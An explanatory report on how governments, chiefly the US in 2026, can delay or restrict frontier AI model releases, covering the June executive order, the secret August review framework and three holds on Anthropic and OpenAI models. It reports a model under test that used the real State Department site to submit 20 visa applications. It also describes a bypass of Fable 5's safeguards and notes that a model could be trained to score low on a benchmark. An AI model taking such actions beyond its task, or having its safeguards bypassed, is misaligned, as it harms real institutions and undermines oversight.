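# Government powers to delay AI model releases, and who decides when a model raises concerns

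## What can a government do when a new AI model worries it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain test some of them before their public release. The testers look for abilities that someone could use to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon.

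Governments differ a good deal in what they can do when a test turns up something alarming. Some rules let an official order the company to wait, or refer the case to a minister who can. Others only let the testers tell the company what they found. A *delay lever* is any power or pressure a government can use to make a developer postpone, limit or suspend a model's release. The definition includes pressure because in 2026 it sometimes had the same effect as a legal order. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun to dictate who got access to the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts can be right, since a company can comply with a request even when no law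 requires it to.

### Why the question became urgent in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that the model showed AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model reproduced flaws and wrote demonstration attacks on them at the first attempt in 83.1% of cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

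Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their code before attackers had a tool as good. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months, but this was a guess.

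Anthropic chose this restriction itself. Government testers had tried the model beforehand, and Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency. But even Anthropic's written safety policy did not require the restriction, according to the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. A less cautious developer with the same test results could have put the model on sale, and it is hard to name a rule that would have stopped it.

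Within weeks, by early May, the White House was considering federal reviews of advanced models before launch, though perhaps without authority to block a release, according to Ticong's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* (2026). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item from the same month, reported that officials were also weighing an order that would require approval before deployment. The order President Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), took a voluntary approach.

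### The stages of a release

Developers rarely release a frontier model all at once, and a government's reach changes as the model moves outward.

The first stage is internal use, when a developer uses a model that it has not released. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. They used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Anthropic's risk report on the model. Rules about releases do not cover such use, and officials may not know that the model exists unless the company tells them. So the decision to delay at this stage is mostly the developer's. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November that the company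 had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it strengthened its monitoring. A developer can also act earlier by delaying training, and Lotz (2026) reported such a delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Trusted partners are organisations that get the model before the public does, usually to fix weaknesses that it could exploit. A government can ask to see the model first or to help choose the partners. The June order provides for both, if the developer agrees.

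In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few chosen users and widens access in steps. This gives officials an option between approving a release and blocking it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. Access can also depend on the type of user. Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer automatic blocks on hacking-related requests for those who qualify.

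After general release, anyone can sign up to use the model, but it still runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can therefore add filters, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. A government can press it to do so, and this can still be effective even though it comes late.

A government that wants to stop an open-weight model has to act before the developer publishes it. Once the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, are public, anyone can download, copy and alter them, and no government order can recall the copies. However, the American review may not cover open-weight models. Digital Journal's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), a news agency report from August, described a process only for closed models, which developers keep under tight control.

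### Evaluating a model and approving it

A government can evaluate a model, measuring what it can do, without deciding whether to approve its release. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), drew a comparison with cars, for which federal staff run crash tests, publish the results and set national safety standards. Government testing of AI has mostly been limited to measurement.

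The American testers work at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It was named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but reports from November 2026 call it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By early May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the federal standards institute that housed the centre. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that the testers can see what the underlying model can do. It is less clear what happens after a bad result. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and the commentator thezvi observed in May, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, that the tests had so far had no consequences.

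Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a state body that began as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It is not a regulator, and it does not intend its tests to certify models as "safe" or "unsafe", according to the trade association techUK (2024). This is partly because the institute considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Anyone who approves models has to rely on tests that can show a dangerous ability but give weaker evidence that a model lacks one, because the testers may have failed to draw it out.

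The British institute also depends on companies' consent, and other governments can interfere. For a time the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June order, its director decides which models qualify for review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this job did not go to a civilian regulator. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. The EU AI Office, part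 of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

When testers find a concern that they cannot resolve, the case may pass to an *escalation tier*, a higher level of authority such as an agency head and then a minister or president. Escalation does not by itself add any power, so a finding that reaches a president may still lead only to a phone call to the company. It can also change who influences the finding. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence the centre's results, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

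Johnson reported that Amodei has suggested Congress could let the same centre decide when a pause is warranted. That would move the centre's role from evaluating models much closer to approving them. It would be a large job for a body that has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

### Five questions that describe any regime

Almost any arrangement for holding back a model comes down to the answers to these questions.

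1. What triggers a review? It may be a test score, an incident, or just the company's decision to submit its model. The AI Safety Institute, as the British body then was, chose models by their estimated risk and relied on companies that had agreed to cooperate. A developer that declines to take part in such a scheme never triggers anything.
2. Who decides? The testers themselves might, or an agency head, a minister, or the company.
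3. How long may the decision take? The *review clock* is the fixed number of days that a government has to examine a model.
4. What happens when the clock runs out without a decision? This is the *default on expiry*: either the model may ship or it must wait. It is easy to overlook, and it settles which side gains when officials hesitate.
5. Who can appeal? The obvious case is a developer that wants to overturn a hold, but a law could also let a tester or an outsider challenge a release.

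Outsiders can't always tell what a government can do when a new AI model worries it, because the government may not publish its framework. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published the voluntary framework it finalised in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system, which is a strong term for a voluntary arrangement.

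### One invented model under three regimes

Suppose a developer has used an imaginary model, Heron, internally since June and wants to release it on 1 September. On 20 August, government testers try Heron on a replica of a bank's network, and it breaks in without help in seven of ten attempts. The best earlier model succeeded in one of ten. The table shows three sets of rules that might apply, with numbers invented for this example.

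| | Advice only | Emergency order | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer chose to share Heron | Testers report a grave danger | Heron exceeds a set level of ability |
| Who decides | The developer | A minister | A regulator |
| Clock | None | The order lasts 60 days | 90 days from the application |
| When time runs out | Heron ships on the developer's date | Heron may ship unless the minister renews | Heron ships or waits, as the law provides |
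| Appeal | No order to appeal against | The developer can go to court | The developer can go to a tribunal |

If the government can only advise, the testers send the developer their result. The developer may hold Heron back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or it may add some filters over a weekend, judge them good enough and launch on time. It can launch even if the testers object that the filters are useless.

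An *emergency order* is a time-limited order to suspend or restrict a model that the developer could otherwise release or leave in use. Heron will still ship on 1 September unless the minister issues an order, so the testers have twelve days to persuade the minister. If the minister signs one on 29 August, the developer has until 28 October to build better filters or let banks use Heron to find their own weak points. The minister must then renew the order or allow Heron's release. The minister can also issue an emergency order after launch, as long as the weights are not already public.

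An *approval gate* is a rule that bars a developer from releasing a model until it has passed a test or received permission. Under this rule, the developer might be able to release Heron on 1 September but could not count on it. The seven break-ins would go on file, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards reduce that number. If the regulator cannot decide, the outcome depends on how the law treats silence. If silence counts as consent, the developer can release Heron on day 91. If it counts as refusal, Heron is delayed, possibly for months, and nobody has to defend a decision to block it. Other models above the threshold wait in the same queue, including ones that turn out to be harmless.

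The fourth row of the table is more informative than the names of these designs. A gate under which silence counts as consent works much like an emergency power, since in both cases an official has to act in time to stop the release. An emergency order that a minister can renew without limit has nearly the same effect as a gate where approval is never given. Under all three sets of rules, the developer's staff keep using Heron, as they have since June, unless the law also covers internal use.

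## What does the 2026 US review framework do when a model raises concerns?

The American framework consists of the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and a more detailed document that officials finished in August and have kept private. The order does not give anyone the power to hold a model back. The August document might set out what officials do after an alarming test, but press accounts of it do not cover this. Outsiders therefore know very little about what can happen to a model during the review, although they know a fair amount about how it enters.

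### What the order provides

In Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave three officials 60 days to produce a test and a procedure for reviewing AI models before their release: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA).

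The test is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials also had to set the score at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*, meaning one that the government designates for review. The NSA director designates these models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the War Department. The order gives none of these advisers a veto. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model scored.

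Because the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would stay below the threshold. The government might still test such a model under separate agreements that CAISI signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes these agreements as covering frontier capabilities in general, before and after release.

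The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and it can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30-day clause is worded as "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offers only a week is still within the terms. The days count back from the release to trusted partners, which would normally come before the public launch. If the developer of Heron, the invented model, wanted to let banks try it on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August, and the public might not get it until October. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release, which leaves out the partner stage.

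The order gives officials work to do during the 30 days. Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse in which the AI industry and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and coordinate the repairs. The 30 days are mainly a head start for defenders, much like the one Anthropic gave its partners with Mythos Preview. This helps with dangers that people can patch but does little about a model whose own behaviour is the problem.

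Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarised the same point. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the basis for such a requirement, but section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included among the administration's "other approaches" its requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

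### Was the May draft voluntary?

Earlier drafts set a longer window of 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Developers could almost certainly have declined to submit their models under the May draft, though reports conflict on this. Politico published a leaked version on 22 May, and an editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to it. A lawyer would hardly describe it that way if the draft had required developers to submit their models, because the signed order only invites them to. The conflicting reports may stem from early May, when officials were reportedly considering an order that would have required approval before deployment. An earlier draft could have contained that requirement, but the leaked one very probably did not.

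The shorter window of thirty days is probably long enough to run a fixed benchmark, but it may be too short to draw out an ability the benchmark doesn't cover or to repair the flaws a model finds. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if the review is too short to identify risks, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or major developers don't take part.

### What is known of the August framework

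In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and the scheme's voluntary nature among the open questions. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff explained the framework to companies the next day.

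Most of what the public knows comes from people who heard about those meetings and spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. They described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" is also broader than the cyber benchmark in the order, and could include biological weapons. A loose threshold lets officials review a model that is dangerous in a way nobody foresaw, but it also lets them skip one without having to explain why. Developers can't tell in advance whether their model is covered.

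The framework leaves out open-weight models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it too.

During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Axios did not specify whose employees, but it probably meant government staff, because the order calls for protection against "insider-risk" when the government receives a model. If it meant the developer's employees, the review would restrict internal use, which release rules don't normally do. Theft of an unreleased model would be worse than most of the outcomes the review could prevent, and the Congressional Research Service noted that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

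Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes sense because the safeguards on an earlier version may change before customers get the model. But by then the company may have set a launch date and lined up customers, so a request to wait would be more disruptive. The order had referred to models "under development", which suggested earlier contact.

The public record contradicts one AI vendor's report in August that the Commerce Department had made the review compulsory. The order gives the department only a consulting role, through its standards institute, and nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory scheme. CBS News still described the framework as voluntary on 10 September. A compulsory review would need another legal basis, and the vendor's report is not good evidence that one exists.

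### The path of a concern

Suppose a government tester finds on day 20 that a model can take over a water utility's control system. The table compares the order and the reported framework on the five questions used to describe any regime.

| | Order of 2 June | August framework, as Axios reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer asks for a designation or offers access | A closed, state-of-the-art model with national security risks |
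| Who decides | The NSA director designates; the developer decides on release | Officials from several offices take part in the review |
| Clock | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days before release |
| When time runs out | Nothing in section 3 stops the release | Not reported |
| Appeal | The order creates no right that anyone can enforce | Not reported |

The tester would presumably tell a superior at CAISSI, as the centre is now called, or at the NSA, depending on who ran the test. If the NSA director had not yet designated the model as covered, the finding might prompt a designation. That would bring the model within the voluntary framework but would not delay its release. Officials might share the result with the developer. They could also ask the developer to give the utility's engineers access to the model before anyone else, so that the engineers could fix the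 vulnerability.

No published text specifies which official would ask a developer to wait, what evidence that official would need, or what would happen if the developer refused. It is also unclear how the offices would settle a disagreement. If the NSA considered a model too dangerous and the Commerce Department wanted it on the market, the dispute would presumably go to senior White House staff and then to the president. This is an inference from how governments usually work, since the order doesn't set out any such process.

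Developers still have reasons to cooperate, because the government buys AI systems and has shown that it can act against a model through other channels. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA director therefore judges models that the agency also has good reason to want.

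Law firms read the order with this in mind. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) recommended that developers consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans. Ropes & Gray called the framework voluntary in form but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" behind it. This helps explain why Conner spoke of de facto licensing. The label is fair if companies believe they can't refuse, although the order itself gives the government only early access and a chance to persuade them.

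People outside the process can't easily check which models the government has reviewed since August, or whether it held any of them. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped, according to an Associated Press article that ABC News carried in November. The order doesn't require officials or developers to announce a review. If a company delayed a launch by three weeks after a private request from the government, its customers might assume the cause was an engineering problem. The lack of a public list of holds is therefore very weak evidence that there have been none.

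### Who is in charge?

The testing centre has been moving closer to the White House for most of the year. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The centre also got a new director that month, but he left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

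In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November may be this arrangement or an extension of it.

The change sends warnings more directly to people who can act on them, but fewer people outside the White House will see them first. The NSA director must consult Cairncross before designating a model, and some of the testers would also work under him. Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be changed or muted in deference to the tech industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because the centre's reports are no longer published.

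On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Days later Trump named four officials to run a Super Intelligence Force, "super intelligence" being his preferred term for AI: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and now also the administration's AI czar; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an under secretary at the War Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

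It soon used mandatory language anyway. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load. On 9 October the force's leaders declared that all AI companies must report incidents at once and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this or punish a failure to report.

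The force's statement rests partly on a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, apparently the September accord. Only six companies had signed it, so it is a weak basis for a mandate on every AI company. Hoefer writes that later that month the force put Michael in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training.

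For a worried official, the advantage of the incident route over the June order is that it can start from something a model has already done, without waiting for a developer to propose a release. But the force's statement includes no power to suspend the model. The force's leaders demanded disclosure, remedies and "concrete safeguards", and left the company to decide whether to keep using the model.

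A foreign laboratory could offer a second opinion on American findings. The administration asked developers to keep unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute so that American agencies would get access first, but it has since dropped the request. The British institute can't delay an American release either, but its staff don't work for the White House, and a second team sometimes finds what the first one missed. It remains unclear whether the August framework restricts sharing unreleased models with the institute, which Conner lists among the open questions. As far as Axios could establish, officials had not settled in August whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

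### The dispute over secrecy

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House did not intend to publish the framework. The White House declined to comment, so others have had to guess at its reasons. There are some good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold. Attackers could also use a published list of tasks to learn which abilities worry the NSA and which systems it considers fragile. Companies may speak more freely about a model's weaknesses if they trust the government to keep what they say confidential.

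These arguments apply much less to the rules of the review. An attacker gains little from learning who signs off on a finding, how long officials have, or whether a developer may object. In September, 28 organisations made roughly this distinction in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions of the framework, but asked it to publish the standards, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needs to see how the voluntary system works before writing a law.

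The coalition complains that secret rules favour the large companies that have read them, and Stan (2026) makes the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. But most small developers have nothing to comply with today, because the framework covers only closed models at the frontier. The disadvantage falls on companies approaching the frontier, and it could be serious for them because they have to plan a launch, raise money or choose between open and closed release without knowing the terms.

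Trump's order publicly told officials to design the framework with AI developers. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October how much influence the companies had. Without the text, nobody can tell whether a vague threshold reflects a security judgement or a company's request.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* highlights a problem that would remain even if the White House published the procedure: the benchmark would stay classified, and one intelligence official would still make the final decision on each model. Members of Congress with security clearances, or an inspector general, could check a sample of those decisions without revealing the benchmark. The June order does not provide for such checks.

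## How did the US government hold models back in 2026?

The US government held models back three times between late April and early July 2026, before officials had finished the August framework. It used a legal order only once, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June. In the other two cases, officials objected to a plan or asked for a change, and the company complied.

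| | Wider access to Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| When officials acted | Late April | 12 June | By 24 June |
| Concern | Security, and computing power for the government's own use | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Abilities like those of Mythos |
| Officials | White House staff | Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices and the Commerce Secretary |
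| Instrument | Private objection | Export licence requirement | Private request |
| Length | Little more than a month | 18 days | 13 days |
| How it ended | Anthropic widened access | Commerce withdrew the requirement | OpenAI released the model to everyone |

### The objection over Mythos Preview

By late April about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. White House officials told the company they disagreed with the plan, according to an administration official who spoke anonymously on the night of 29 April (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

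Officials were worried about both security and computing power. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, and others believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. They feared that more users would limit the government's own access to the model, which the NSA was already using, according to The Decoder, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. This second worry is that of a large customer protecting its own access, and a safety tester would have no reason to raise it. Anthropic replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additional organisations with the government.

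No official publicly cited a law. thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal say, but thought Anthropic was wise not to go ahead and find out what would happen. thezvi added that the European Union had been pressing the company to give important European firms access, so the objection also affected foreign companies that wanted to check their own software.

The hold seems to have ended without an announcement. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June. Anthropic had proposed a total of 120 in April. It is unclear whether the company found more computing power, satisfied officials about security, or repeated its request until they agreed.

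### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that sent certain requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter lacked specific details of the security concern.

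Amazon raised the concern after its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

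That test came from the company with the most to lose, and others described a more serious failure. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. The accounts conflict on the main question to settle before recalling a product, which is whether the workaround unlocked anything that weaker models couldn't do.

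The accounts also conflict about the hours before the letter. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly and had claimed that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call was a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details. Officials in three parts of the government felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. By the administration's own account, then, the decision depended heavily on the company's attitude as well as on what the model could do.

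Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", after talks that included Tom Brown, one of the company's founders. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for government testing and research. These promises may matter more than the filter, which mainly stopped Fable 5 from doing something that eight other models could do.

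### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national anywhere.

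The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One regulates exports for military intelligence purposes and covers users from certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision easily fits this use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a rule about certain countries should cover all foreigners.

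A more basic difficulty is whether using Fable 5 involves an "export" at all. Under the rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the model's parameters or code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though skilled people can sometimes recover the source code from it.

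The order's legal basis was much stronger for foreign employees who handled the parameters directly than for ordinary customers. The Trump administration had itself weakened the alternative in May 2025 by rescinding a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model parameters.

In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and who would decide when to restore access.

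Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on "a phone call", but declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but they leave it unclear what finding justified the order.

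A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so the order had its effect in less time than a court usually takes to rule on such an order.

### The request over GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the Fable 5 suspension. The White House offices for cybersecurity, led by Sean Cairncross, and for science and technology, led by Michael Kratsios, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

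OpenAI's own results partly support that comparison. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But in trials on the code of two web browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack without assembling a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its own "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

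Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the limited release on 24 June and said the government would approve access customer by customer. The company planned to start with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Lutnick called Altman and advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off.

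The preview began on 26 June, the day OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone. The company said it was acting at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. It also said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a broader release within weeks.

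CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had permission to go ahead. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, who included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He didn't specify the changes (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*), so outsiders can't judge whether the wait made the model safer. Altman thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

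The government's intervention was quick, but the rule that triggered it is hard to identify. On 22 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI updated a specialised security model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it rivalled Mythos and met far less political resistance. Commerce had stopped Mythos 5 even though it was for a small group of defenders, so the fact that GPT-5.5-Cyber was for security professionals may not fully explain the difference.

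### Why comply with a request?

OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request, as far as the public record shows, and Anthropic could have added its 70 organisations in April. Informal pressure delayed both companies because the government had other ways to hurt or help them.

One source of leverage is the government's spending. It can make cooperation on testing a condition of selling to it, even without a law that covers the whole market, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argued in comments that thezvi collected in May. Anthropic is a counterexample. It refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk, yet by June investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Still, Anthropic had reasons to avoid another fight in April. The White House chief of staff and Bessent had met Amodei that month, and both sides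 called the meeting productive, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026).

Export rules probably explain OpenAI's decision better. When officials made their request, one letter had already kept Anthropic's best models offline for almost two weeks. Such a letter takes effect at once, needs no agreement from other departments and can arrive without warning. A company that challenged one in court might win and still lose a month of sales. Kessler was unusually open for an official about the threat behind a voluntary scheme, telling the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the voluntary path.

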